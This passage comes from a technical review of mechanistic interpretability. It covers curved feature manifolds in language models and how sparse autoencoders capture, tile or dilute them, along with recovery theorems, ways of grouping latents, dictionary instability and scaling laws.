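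The 150 averages form a twisting curve, and six principal components capture 95 per cent of their variance. A linear probe on the activations after layer 1 still predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, so a good linear readout does not show that a feature is a straight line.

Two interventions link this subspace to line breaking. Removing it has a large effect on the model's loss only where the next token is a line break. In a prompt with 42 characters on the current line, Gurnee and colleagues also changed whether the model broke the line by replacing the average activation for the true count with the average for another count, within the six dimensions alone.

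They give two reasons why one dimension would not be enough. First, if 150 counts lay along a ray, far enough apart to withstand noise, the vectors for the largest counts would have to be far longer than those for the smallest. Second, the model has to compare the count with the line width. If each had only one dimension, an attention head could only multiply the two numbers, and the product rises steadily without marking a threshold. With several dimensions, the head can rotate one curve relative to the other. Before this rotation, the probe directions for a count and for the equal line width have a cosine similarity of about 0.25. Afterwards, each count aligns almost perfectly with a slightly larger width, so the head responds when the end of the line is near.

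The curve describes averages, and single activations scatter around it. Probes trained to predict the character count have a root-mean-square error of about 5 characters. There is also some evidence from other networks. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* reports SAE latents in open models whose activations rise and fall with position in the line.

### Circles from the statistics of text

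Curves of this kind also appear in word embedding models, which aren't trained to do arithmetic or break lines. These models learn one vector per word from counts of which words occur near each other. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) start from the observation that how often two months occur together, relative to chance, depends mainly on the interval between them. They call this translation symmetry.

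The embeddings encode the leading eigenvectors of a matrix of normalised co-occurrences. If the entries depend only on the interval around a cycle, these eigenvectors are sines and cosines. Take the four seasons, with an entry of 1 for a season with itself, 0.4 for neighbouring seasons and 0 for opposite ones. After subtracting the mean, we get these coordinates:

| Season | First | Second | Third |
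|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 0.71 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Spring | 0 | 0.71 | −0.22 |
| Summer | −0.71 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Autumn | 0 | −0.71 | −0.22 |

The first two coordinates place the seasons in order around a circle. The third alternates twice as fast and bends the circle up and down. With more words come faster waves. If co-occurrence decays exponentially with the interval, at a rate set by a range $\sigma$, the wave of frequency $k_n$ has an amplitude proportional to

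$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1 + \sigma^2 k_n^2}}.$$

Low-frequency waves therefore dominate, so a plot of two components looks like a clean circle. Years do not wrap around, so the same reasoning predicts an open, rippled curve for them.

In one test, Karkada and colleagues took a co-occurrence matrix for 25,000 words from Wikipedia and deleted every entry that paired two months. The months still formed a circle in the right order in the 1,000-dimensional embeddings (the plot leaves out May). Seasonal words supply the missing information. For example, "ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August". Number words, which have no season, could not replace the seasonal words.

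Karkada and colleagues' proofs cover only word embeddings. For large language models, they show a close match but have no derivation. When a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the representations of the months become more circular from layer to layer, which word-pair counts alone do not explain. The theory also doesn't extend directly to the character count, since no word stands for "42 characters so far". Claude 3.5 Haiku has to build that curve from the outputs of several attention heads.

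Still, the theory explains why GPT2 could have a circle of weekdays and fail at weekday arithmetic. A circle may simply reflect the training text, so only an intervention can show that a model uses it. Models that do the arithmetic may also use a more complicated mechanism than rotation around a circle of weekdays. Karkada and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Feucht and colleagues whose title states that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts.

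### Adding curved features

Bhalla and colleagues write their additive mixture of manifolds as

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} f_i(m_i), \qquad m_i \in \mathcal{M}_i, \quad |S| \ll m.$$

Here $\mathcal{M}_1, \dots, \mathcal{M}_m$ are low-dimensional manifolds, one per feature, $S$ is the small set of features present, and $f_i$ maps points of $\mathcal{M}_i$ into activation space. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) uses a similar sum in which each feature has its own subspace. Bhalla and colleagues don't claim that networks satisfy the equation exactly, and they call the word "manifold" partly convention and partly hope.

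If every manifold is a ray, each term is a multiple of a fixed direction, $f_i(m_i) = z_i d_i$ with $z_i \geq 0$. The equation then becomes $x = \sum_{i \in S} z_i d_i$, which is the linear picture. (The formal definition requires compact manifolds, so each strength needs an upper limit.)

A mixed case has one feature on a circle in the plane of the first two coordinates and another on a segment along the third. The position $t$ on the segment runs from 1 to 2. The circle's radius $r$ is fixed at 1, or varies from 1 to 2 if the circular feature can vary in intensity. An absent feature contributes zero.

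| Features present | Points | Dimension with $r$ fixed | Dimension with $r$ free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $(0, 0, 0)$ | 0 | 0 |
| Segment only | $(0, 0, t)$ | 1 | 1 |
| Circle only | $(r\cos\theta, r\sin\theta, 0)$ | 1 | 2 |
| Both | $(r\cos\theta, r\sin\theta, t)$ | 2 | 3 |

With a fixed radius, the points with both features form the wall of a cylinder, and no point has dimension 3. With a free radius, they form a thick-walled tube, and dimensions 0, 1, 2 and 3 all occur. The free radius is probably closer to real features. Engels and colleagues found that the strongest component of their weekday cloud is intensity, which changes the circle's radius and makes the shape a cone.

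As with sparse linear sums, the pieces keep their separate dimensions only because the strengths stay above zero. If $r$ and $t$ could both shrink to zero, the four pieces would merge into a solid cylinder.

### Two readings of the linear representation hypothesis

Whether such features contradict the linear representation hypothesis depends on what "linear" means. In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah argues that one-dimensional features are not essential to the hypothesis. On his account, a representation is linear if features combine by addition and scaling a feature's vector changes only the feature's intensity. Each point on a feature's manifold then defines a ray along which the meaning stays the same, and only a change in angle changes the meaning.

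Bhalla and colleagues limit the hypothesis to one direction per concept, which excludes curved features. They add that distances between points on a manifold carry meaning, whereas the hypothesis is mainly about directions. Engels and colleagues accept calling their features either linear, because each lies in a low-dimensional subspace, or non-linear, because that subspace has more than one dimension.

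Much of this dispute is about a word, since both sides accept the weekday circle and agree that features add. But Olah's condition on scaling excludes some shapes. If position on the segment in the example stands for temperature, doubling the vector means a higher temperature, whereas the condition requires it to mean the same temperature represented more strongly. To represent temperature and intensity separately, the network would need two dimensions and a fan of rays, such as $(s, st)$ for temperature $t$ at intensity $s$. The weekday circle satisfies the condition, at least roughly, because the model's answer depends on the angle.

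### Codes that use magnitude

A code that violates both readings exists in small recurrent networks. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained networks to read up to nine random symbols and repeat them. All the networks learned the task, with accuracies between 95 and 100 per cent. The researchers then tried to change stored symbols by editing the hidden state under three hypotheses about the code. The table gives the share of edits that produced the intended output:

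| Hidden size | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| A subspace for each pair of neighbours | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A magnitude for each position | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

In the third code, each symbol has a direction, and the symbol's position determines how much the network scales that direction. With scales of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the network would store the sequence A, B, A as $1.01\,e_A + 0.1\,e_B$, and B, A, A as $e_B + 0.11\,e_A$. "A in first place" and "A in second place" share a direction, so each concept does not have its own. Multiplying $e_A$ by 0.1 also changes its meaning from "A in first place" to "A in second place", which violates Olah's condition on scaling.

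The code is still additive. To replace A with B at some position, Csordás and colleagues add the difference between the two symbols' vectors, multiplied by that position's scale. The code even fits the equation for an additive mixture if each manifold is the finite, zero-dimensional set of scaled symbol vectors for one position. However, it does not give each position a separate subspace.

Csordás and colleagues credit Smith's *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) with distinguishing a weak hypothesis, that networks encode some concepts linearly, from a strong one, that they encode all concepts linearly. The small networks are a counterexample to the strong hypothesis, but they do not show that large language models use magnitude codes, and the recurrent networks with 512 or more dimensions had separate subspaces for each position. If a language model did use a magnitude code,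 an SAE could learn an atom for A and reconstruct the activations well, but A's position in the sequence would be hidden in the exact value of the atom's latent.

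## How sparse autoencoders represent a curved feature

An SAE can only add up fixed directions, called atoms, but it can reconstruct a circle exactly in more than one way. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three kinds of code, which they call capture, shattering and dilution. The codes differ in how many atoms cover the curve and how many of those are active at once.

### Three codes for a circle

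Take a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin, and let $u(\theta)$ be the point at angle $\theta$. If latents could be negative, two perpendicular atoms would be enough, with latents $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$. But with non-negative latents, two atoms reach only the wedge between them. Three atoms set 120 degrees apart reach the whole circle, two at a time. This is capture: a small fixed group of atoms spans the entire curve. (Bhalla and colleagues allow only as many atoms as the flat subspace around the curve has dimensions, so by their definition three atoms are one too many.)

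In shattering, each atom covers its own stretch of the circle, and moving along the circle switches one atom off and the next one on. The error at a point is $\sin\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the angle between the point and the nearest atom. Keeping the error below 0.1 everywhere takes 32 atoms, and keeping it below 0.01 takes 315.

For dilution, place twelve atoms $d_i$ at angles $\theta_i$, 30 degrees apart, and set

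$$z_i = \tfrac{1}{3}\max\bigl(0, \cos(\theta - \theta_i)\bigr).$$

The sum of the $z_i d_i$ is exactly $u(\theta)$. The atoms form six opposite pairs, and each pair contributes $\tfrac{1}{3}\cos(\theta-\theta_i)\,d_i$, whichever of its atoms is active. A ReLU encoder can compute these latents directly. Each atom now responds to half of the circle, and its response rises and falls smoothly.

| Code | Atoms | Active at a typical point | Largest error |
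|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Shattering | 32 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Dilution | 12 | 6 | 0 |

Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling, because different atoms respond to different parts of the curve. Bhalla and colleagues compare these atoms to place cells in the hippocampus, each of which fires when an animal is in a particular place.

### Why an SAE might use extra atoms

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, give two reasons. Suppose that a feature has a fixed length $t$ and takes every direction within some patch of a $d$-dimensional subspace. If at most $k$ atoms may be active for it, with $k < d$, then an error of at most $\varepsilon$ requires at least

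$$C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

atoms, where $C$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$. For a circle with one active atom the exponent is 1, which is why ten times the precision took about ten times as many atoms above. For a six-dimensional feature with one active atom the exponent is 5, and ten times the precision takes 100,000 times as many. Once $k$ reaches $d$, a basis of $d$ atoms is enough, provided that latents may be negative.

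The bound explains shattering under a tight budget, but the other reason applies even when the budget is generous. A point midway between two perpendicular atoms needs latents of 0.71 and 0.71, which sum to 1.41, whereas an atom that points straight at it needs a single latent of 1. An SAE that penalizes the sum of its latents can therefore reduce the penalty by adding atoms in between. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that some such addition always lowers the best attainable loss when the feature is spread evenly over a sphere and the penalty is not too strong. Their result covers only the sum penalty, but there is probably a similar effect in a TopK SAE, where an atom that points straight at a common value frees one of the k active latents for another feature.

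### The recovery theorem

Bhalla and colleagues also prove a theorem about when capture does occur. Suppose that a curved feature lies in a flat subspace of dimension $k$ and that some $k$ atoms span exactly this subspace. Let $\mu$ be the coherence of the dictionary, meaning the largest dot product between any two of its atoms, ignoring signs. If

$$\mu < \frac{1}{2k-1}$$

and the SAE reconstructs every point of the feature with an error of at most $\lambda$, then those $k$ atoms alone reconstruct it with an error of at most a constant times $\lambda$. Here $k$ is the dimension of one feature's subspace and not the SAE's L0.

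For a circle, $k$ is 2 and the coherence must be below 1/3. Among any three lines through the origin of a plane, two are at most 60 degrees apart, so their atoms have an absolute dot product of at least 0.5. The condition therefore allows at most two atoms in the plane of the circle, which excludes all three codes in the table. The theorem shows that a sparse code will use the right atoms if the dictionary contains them and no similar atoms, but it does not show whether training produces such a dictionary.

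The theorem also assumes an ideal encoder. In their appendix, Bhalla and colleagues keep the trained dictionary but compute the codes by orthogonal matching pursuit. This algorithm repeatedly selects the atom that best matches the part of the activation not yet explained, refitting all the selected coefficients after each selection. An SAE's encoder computes every latent in a single pass and may return a worse code from the same dictionary. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) calls this shortfall the amortization gap. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that the gap cannot be zero for an encoder made of one linear map and a simple non-linearity, even where the sparse code is recoverable in principle.

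The theorem depends on its assumption about the encoder. Five atoms spread as far apart as possible in four dimensions have pairwise dot products of −1/4 and sum to zero. A circle in the plane of $d_1$ and $d_2$ meets the theorem's condition because 1/4 is less than 1/3. Matching pursuit codes the point $-d_1$ correctly, with a coefficient of −1 on $d_1$. An SAE with non-negative latents can reconstruct the same point only as $d_2 + d_3 + d_4 + d_5$. This reconstruction has zero error, but its $d_1$ and $d_2$ terms alone miss the point by 1.2, more than the circle's radius.

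### One feature and many

The theorem covers one feature by itself, whereas an activation normally contains several, and an encoder must find the atoms for all of them. To guarantee this for every possible combination, the condition would have to hold with $k$ equal to the total number of active atoms. For 64 active atoms, the coherence would have to be below 1/127, or about 0.0079. But $n$ unit vectors in $d$ dimensions cannot all be nearly perpendicular. By the Welch bound, their coherence is at least

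$$\sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d(n-1)}},$$

which is about 0.0146 for the 32,768 atoms and 4,096 dimensions of a typical SAE in the study. This comparison is only arithmetic, and Bhalla and colleagues do not make it. It implies that no dictionary of this size can have the guarantee for 64 active atoms. Even a dictionary that reached the Welch bound would have it for no more than 34.

The requirement for a single feature is much easier to meet. The limit of 1/3 for a circle is far above the Welch bound, and 32,768 random directions in 4,096 dimensions would have a coherence of about 0.09, low enough for features of up to five dimensions. But a trained dictionary is not random, and its coherence is the maximum over about 537 million pairs of atoms, so one pair of near-duplicates voids the guarantee for every feature.

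Still, the condition is sufficient but not necessary. It guarantees recovery even for the worst combination of atoms, and sparse codes for typical combinations can often be recovered when the condition is far from met. A dictionary that violates the condition may still capture some features, so only experiments can show what trained SAEs do.

### Landmarks instead of directions

Some SAEs treat atoms as points, or landmarks. Their latents are non-negative and sum to one, so each reconstruction is a weighted average of landmarks. These SAEs can follow a single curve closely, but Bhalla and colleagues argue that they cannot separate features that are added together.

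The earlier cylinder wall is formed by a circle and a segment that runs from 1 to 2 along the third coordinate. Every landmark on this wall has a height of at least 1, so it is at least 1 away from the circle itself. By the general lemma, every landmark is at least $\delta - \varepsilon$ away from one feature, where $\delta$ is the smallest length of the other feature's vector and $\varepsilon$ is the precision of the landmarks. Representing every combination of twelve positions around the circle and five along the segment also takes 60 landmarks, whereas separate groups of atoms would take 17 atoms in total.

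The lemma assumes that the two features lie in perpendicular subspaces and are always present together. If the segment were sometimes absent, some landmarks could lie on the circle. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that taking a separate weighted average for each group of landmarks might avoid the problem, but they leave this to future work and study SAEs with directions instead.

### Known shapes at different budgets

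To test the theory on data with known features, Bhalla and colleagues built activations from eight types of shape: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. Six versions of each type gave 48 features. They centred each feature, scaled it to the same average size and placed it in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Every evaluation sample was the sum of one point from each of four features, plus a tiny amount of noise.

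They then trained TopK SAEs with 512 atoms and between 3 and 25 active latents. For each feature, they selected the *n* atoms whose directions best covered its subspace, deleted all other latents and measured the fraction of the feature's variance that remained in the reconstruction. A fraction near 1 when *n* equals the dimension of the subspace indicates that the selected atoms capture the feature.

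The SAEs captured the features best with an intermediate number of active latents. With too few, they tiled the features, and with too many, they diluted them. The groups of atoms were cleanest with about 8 to 16 active latents, which fits the data because the shapes' subspaces average 2.6 dimensions, so four features need about 10.5.

Two properties of the benchmark limit what one can conclude from it. First, the dimensions of the 48 subspaces add up to only 126 in a 128-dimensional space, so a single linear map could in principle separate all the features. By Bhalla and colleagues' definition, the features are not in superposition, although their random subspaces overlap. Real activations are presumably harder to separate. Second, the score barely accounts for latents being non-negative. If the two best atoms for a centred circle are perpendicular, they can reconstruct only a quarter of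 it exactly and explain at most half of its variance, so even an ideal SAE would need a third atom to score near 1.

### Curved features in Llama 3.1

The main experiment used activations from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. Bhalla and colleagues trained 25 SAEs of five types: ReLU with a sum penalty, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka, which arranges its dictionary in nested groups. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 atoms, and L0 was 64, 128 or 256 for all but the ReLU type. They analysed the 16 SAEs that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance in activations. They used short prompts to study nine features, including weekdays, years, temperatures, colours and ages.

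Measured with the same score as before, the explained variance kept growing as atoms were added, well past the dimension of each feature's subspace, before it levelled off. No small group of atoms fully accounted for the features, and Bhalla and colleagues conclude that current SAEs dilute them. Their curve is an average over features and SAE types, so it could hide a few cases of capture. Some of the extra atoms may also represent other differences between the prompts, such as the time of day in the weekday prompts.

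Dalili and Mahdavi report a similar spread in Mistral-7B, where 77 latents of an SAE respond to the names of months. The twelve that contribute most account for only 28 per cent of the group's total activation.

Bhalla and colleagues also plotted individual latents against position on a curve. For calendar years, most SAEs had some latents for the last digit, which become active every ten years, and others that carry information about the decade. They describe this as tiling, since each latent responds to a limited part of the curve and the responses vary smoothly. But a last-digit latent responds at many separate places along the curve. With ten latents for digits and twenty for decades, an SAE could identify each of 200 years using two active latents, which looks more like two features combining than a fragmented curve.

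Temperature raises a related problem, which is that an SAE can split even a straight feature between two latents. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, an account of the study by Goodfire, where much of the work was done, mentions one latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" and another for extreme heat, each active at its own end of the scale. Bhalla and colleagues list temperature as a line. If that line runs in both directions from the average activation, non-negative latents need two opposite atoms to represent it, so one would expect a cold latent and a hot latent even without curvature.

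In the space around the weekdays, the shape of the regions where each latent dominates also depends on the type of SAE. Their boundaries are angular for TopK and straight for the ReLU type. This agrees with *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025), which claims that the assumptions built into each SAE shape which concepts it can detect.

### Grouping latents by when they are active

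If a feature is spread over many atoms, a researcher has to find out which atoms belong together. Engels and colleagues found their circles of weekdays and months by grouping atoms that point in similar directions, but this method can miss groups. Atoms that capture a plane may be perpendicular, just like unrelated atoms. When atoms tile a circle, neighbours have a dot product near 1, but atoms a quarter of the circle apart have a dot product of 0, and opposite atoms have a dot product of −1.

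Bhalla and colleagues instead look at when latents are active. They set $s_a = 1$ if latent $a$ is active and $s_a = -1$ if it is not, and fit an Ising model, which physicists devised for magnets:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Bigl(\sum_{a<b} J_{ab}\, s_a s_b + \sum_a h_a s_a\Bigr).$$

The number $h_a$ accounts for how often latent $a$ is active overall. The coupling $J_{ab}$ describes how $a$ and $b$ depend on each other given the states of all other latents. If two latents are correlated only because both depend on a third, their coupling is zero. Latents with a positive coupling tend to be active together, and those with a negative coupling tend not to be.

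Capture should therefore produce a small group of latents with mostly positive couplings. Shattering should produce a large group with mostly negative couplings, and dilution a large group with a mix of positive and negative couplings. The procedure searches for communities of latents with strong couplings, regardless of sign, then checks that the codes of each community vary in only a few dimensions.

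Bhalla and colleagues compared Ising couplings with other measures of similarity on nine latents, the best three each for colours, weekdays and temperature. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation, which is how often one latent is active given that another is, separated the three features most cleanly. Similarity of direction and correlation of activation strength did not separate them. The test was small, and it showed no clear advantage for the Ising model over conditional co-activation.

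The procedure recovered temperature, colours and political bias as separate groups when applied without labels to a BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 64. It also found a group that nobody had looked for, which corresponds to the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. These examples show that the procedure can suggest hypotheses, but not how many of its groups are genuine.

Errors are likely because latents for subjects that occur together, such as flour and teaspoons in recipes, may be directly coupled without belonging to one geometric object. Exclusion is also hard to detect among rare latents. If two latents are each active on one token in 10,000, they should coincide by chance only once in 100 million tokens, so their never coinciding in a smaller sample is weak evidence that they exclude each other.

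Bhalla and colleagues consider recovering groups of latents after training possible but unreliable, because latents that respond to several features blur the signal, and they call the procedure a workaround. In practice they find dilution, a case in which their theory predicts no well-defined groups. Goodfire doubts that grouping an SAE's directions after training is the most efficient approach and is working on new architectures. Block-sparse dictionaries build the groups into training instead.

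### Reading a single latent

A latent's label may describe only part of a larger feature. The label for the cold-weather latent can be accurate, but the text may still be about temperature when the latent is inactive. Anyone who used the latent to detect weather would miss text about mild and hot days.

The strength of a latent is also harder to interpret. For a one-dimensional feature, a larger value means more of the feature. In the diluted circle above, a latent has the same value 40 degrees before its peak as 40 degrees after it, so the latents have to be read together to find the position. Bhalla and colleagues got the most faithful picture of the weekdays and colours by projecting activations onto the subspace spanned by a group's atoms, rather than using the latents as coordinates.

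Latents with similar labels do not necessarily tile a curve. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) examined five latents of a single SAE whose descriptions refer broadly to coffee. For each latent, the researchers chose ten words that should activate it strongly according to its description. All five latents responded to all five lists, and none responded clearly more to its own. The descriptions were too poor to distinguish the latents, so they could not be used to place them along a common scale. Testing for tiling would require varying a known quantity, such as temperature, and plotting each latent's response.

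Latents can also fragment for reasons unrelated to curvature. In vision models, Mencattini and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training loss, which is computed separately for each image patch. Shuffling the patches leaves the loss unchanged, so it does not favour one latent that covers a whole object over several that cover scattered parts of it. They added a term to the loss that rewards agreement between neighbouring patches. On synthetic data built from fixed directions, this improved the recovery of known concepts in 288 of 300 settings.

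### Unstable dictionaries and weak steering

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that tiling partly explains several known weaknesses of SAEs, including instability. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) describes instability as the tendency of two SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds to learn substantially different dictionaries. Curved features could contribute to this because a set of atoms spaced evenly around a circle works equally well after any rotation.

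Bhalla and colleagues tested a consequence of this idea by comparing different SAEs with optimal transport, which matches one set of latents to another with the least total mismatch. The atoms' directions matched poorly. The latents' responses to random text matched slightly better, and their responses to the points of a single curved feature matched well. Different SAEs thus seem to preserve the same geometry with different atoms. But this doesn't show that curvature causes the differences, since SAEs could also use different atoms for straight features.

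If two SAEs tile the same circle finely, they will disagree little by the usual measures, even if one tiling is rotated relative to the other. With twelve evenly spaced atoms each, every atom in one SAE is within 15 degrees of an atom in the other, a cosine similarity of at least 0.97. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) counts two atoms as a match above 0.7. By that standard, two SAEs trained on Gemini text embeddings with different seeds shared 91.8 per cent of their atoms at a width of 512, 87.0 per cent at 4,096 and 54.5 per cent at 32,768. Evenly tiled circles cannot account for the unmatched atoms, although features with more dimensions might.

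*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) gives evidence for and against the tiling explanation. In a synthetic model with multidimensional features, autoencoders trained with different seeds recovered the same subspaces but different latents, as the explanation requires. In real language models, however, the unstable latents contributed little to reconstruction or prediction and mostly responded to rare surface forms of words, so they do not look like pieces of an important curve.

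Training is another source of instability. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes this to the separate encoder and decoder and the freedom to rescale them, and reports much better agreement between seeds in Gemma 2 2B after changing the training method. Since the activations and their geometry stayed the same, curvature cannot fully explain the instability.

Latents from different seeds may also agree only partly. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) compares two such latents that share the top tokens "mom", "dad" and "my". The estimated matching assigns 98.75 per cent of the first latent's activity to the second, but that makes up only 54.76 per cent of the second's activity. The first latent seems to cover part of what the second covers, which could happen with either a straight or a curved feature.

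The other weakness is that adding a single atom to an activation often steers a model poorly. Tiling could cause this. Suppose each day on the weekday circle has an atom pointing at its corner of the heptagon, and that a Monday activation and Tuesday's atom both have length 1. Adding the atom to the activation gives a vector of length 1.8 at 26 degrees from Monday, halfway between the two days. Adding five times the atom gives a vector of length 5.7 at about 43 degrees, still short of Tuesday's 51. Reaching Tuesday would also require removing Monday's contribution.

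This explanation is plausible, but Bhalla and colleagues did not test it directly. Their steering experiment used principal components, not SAE atoms, to move activations between the averages for neighbouring values. It supports the claim that the model uses the curves. Researchers could test the claim about SAEs by steering the same model with one atom and with its whole group, then comparing the results.

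## Geometry and the returns to a wider dictionary

An SAE needs more atoms to tile curved features than to capture them. A wider SAE, meaning one with a larger dictionary, has more atoms. How much the extra width helps depends on how fast the error falls as width grows and on which features the SAE uses the extra atoms for.

### The scaling law

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with up to 16 million atoms on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4. They found that the error at convergence follows the law

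$$L(n,k) = A(k)\,n^{-\alpha(k)} + B(k),$$

where $n$ is the number of atoms and $k$ the number of active latents. $L$ is the squared error as a fraction of the error from always predicting the average activation. The first term is the reducible error, which shrinks as the dictionary grows: $A(k)$ sets its size and $\alpha(k)$ how fast it falls. The second term, $B(k)$, is a floor that doesn't depend on width. For $k = 50$, their fitted coefficients give $A = 1.68$, $\alpha = 0.18$ and $B = 0.19$, and so these errors:

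| Atoms | Reducible error | Floor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| 131,072 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| 16,777,216 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.27 |

Doubling the width removes about 12 per cent of the reducible error, and halving that error takes a dictionary about 46 times as wide. With more active latents (a larger $k$), the error falls faster as width grows, and the floor is lower. The law holds only while $k$ is small compared with the dimension of the activation space, since reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches that dimension.

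Gao and colleagues did not expect a floor, because an infinitely wide SAE could have an atom for every direction and reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent. $B$ is therefore an extrapolation from finite widths and may represent error that falls very slowly. They suggest that activations contain components with different amounts of structure, possibly including pure noise. When they trained SAEs on 768-dimensional Gaussian noise, the exponent was only 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for GPT2-Small activations of similar dimension. With an exponent of 0.04, making the dictionary 1,000 times as wide removes only 24 per cent of the error, so the error would be hard to distinguish from a constant.

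### Tiling or new features

Michaud and colleagues asked what a wider SAE does with its new atoms, using a model that Ari Brill had devised for the scaling of neural networks. They assume that each atom serves one feature and that features occupy perpendicular subspaces, which can be only roughly true of real networks. The expected loss, including the sparsity penalty, is then a sum over features,

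$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the frequency of feature $i$ and $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on it when it has $n_i$ atoms. The best SAE divides its atoms so as to minimize this sum.

Suppose that the most common feature is a manifold, and that its loss falls as $n^{-b}$ when $n$ atoms tile it. All other features are discrete and need one atom each, and the $i$-th most common has a relative frequency of $i^{-(1+a)}$. One more atom on the manifold saves about $b\,n^{-(1+b)}$, while one more discrete feature saves about $i^{-(1+a)}$. At the optimum the two savings are equal:

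$$b\,n^{-(1+b)} = i^{-(1+a)}.$$

If $b$ is smaller than $a$, then $n$ must grow faster than $i$, and the manifold takes a growing share of the dictionary. With $a = 0.5$, $b = 0.05$ and 100 million atoms, this equation leaves only about 2.9 million atoms for other features. Michaud and colleagues got a similar result, 3 million features, in a simulation with $b$ far below $a$. With $b = 1$ instead, the manifold would take about one million atoms and leave the other 99 million.

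They also solved the case in which every feature is a manifold with the same $b$. If $a < b$, the number of features the SAE finds grows in proportion to its width $N$, and the loss falls as $N^{-a}$. If $b < a$, the number of features grows only as $N^{(1+b)/(1+a)}$, and the loss falls as $N^{-b}$. The loss follows a power law in both cases, so a clean scaling curve doesn't show that a wider SAE is finding new features.

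To estimate $b$, they trained small SAEs on one synthetic shape at a time. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, the loss was still falling at 10,000 atoms, with $b$ at about 0.05. When the length of the vectors also varied, from 0.5 to 2, the loss levelled off at about two atoms per dimension. The SAEs had probably learned a basis, with one atom for the positive direction of each axis and one for the negative. The weekday feature also varies in length, and if this is typical, tiling is unlikely to use most of a dictionary's atoms. But Bhalla and colleagues found curved features spread over many atoms in Llama 3.1, so SAEs trained on real activations may behave differently from these small ones, which each had only one feature to represent.

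The estimate of $a$ is less convincing. Michaud and colleagues ranked the latents of two SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, by how often they fire. Frequency fell with rank as a power law, with exponents of −0.74 and −0.57, and they inferred that $a$ is between about 0.5 and 0.7. But in their model the exponent is $-(1+a)$, so these slopes would make $a$ negative (−0.26 and −0.43), and tiling would be harmless for any positive $b$. Latent frequencies also don't reliably reflect feature frequencies, because tiling replaces one common feature with many rarer latents and so flattens the curve.

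Fine tiling of a low-dimensional feature should also produce many atoms pointing in nearly the same direction. In Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, few atoms had such a close neighbour. Some SAEs had 10 to 100 atoms with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the one SAE that Michaud and colleagues examined, each of those neighbours was a dead latent that never fired in over 250 million tokens. This is evidence against fine tiling of circles and similar shapes. Features with many dimensions could still use up many atoms without any two being close together. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs use most of their atoms for tiling.

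### The error of a flat approximation

Curvature affects the error in a way that one can work out for a single curve. Near any point, a smooth curve departs from its tangent line by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\kappa s^2$ at distance $s$, where $\kappa$ is the curvature (for a circle, one divided by the radius). This error is called second-order because it grows with the square of the distance. A straight chord that joins two points on the curve, each a distance $h$ from the middle, misses the curve by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\kappa h^2$ in the middle. If $m$ equal chords cover a curve of length $\ell$, then $h = \ell/2m$, and the largest error is about

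$$\frac{\kappa \ell^2}{8m^2}.$$

An SAE can produce such chords with two active latents. If $m$ atoms are directed at evenly spaced points on the circle $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta, 2)$, weighted sums of two neighbouring atoms include the chord between their points, so the error is at most $1 - \cos(\pi/m)$. Keeping this below 0.1 takes 7 atoms, below 0.01 takes 23, and below 0.001 takes 71. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes about three times as many atoms, compared with about ten times as many when tiling with one active atom. With three active latents, three atoms whose rays enclose the circle reconstruct it exactly. The second-order error therefore arises only when there are too few active atoms to span the directions in which the curve bends.

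For a feature of dimension $d$, halving the size of the flat pieces multiplies their number by $2^d$. If the number of atoms $n$ grows in proportion to the number of pieces, the squared error behaves like

$$\kappa^2 n^{-4/d}.$$

Doubling the number of atoms cuts the squared error to a sixteenth for a curve, but by only 13 per cent for a feature of dimension 20. In this idealized calculation, dimension sets how fast the error falls, and curvature multiplies the error by a constant. Neither creates an error floor, although at high dimension the error could fall slowly enough to look as if it had reached one.

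### Geometry across the layers of Gemma 2

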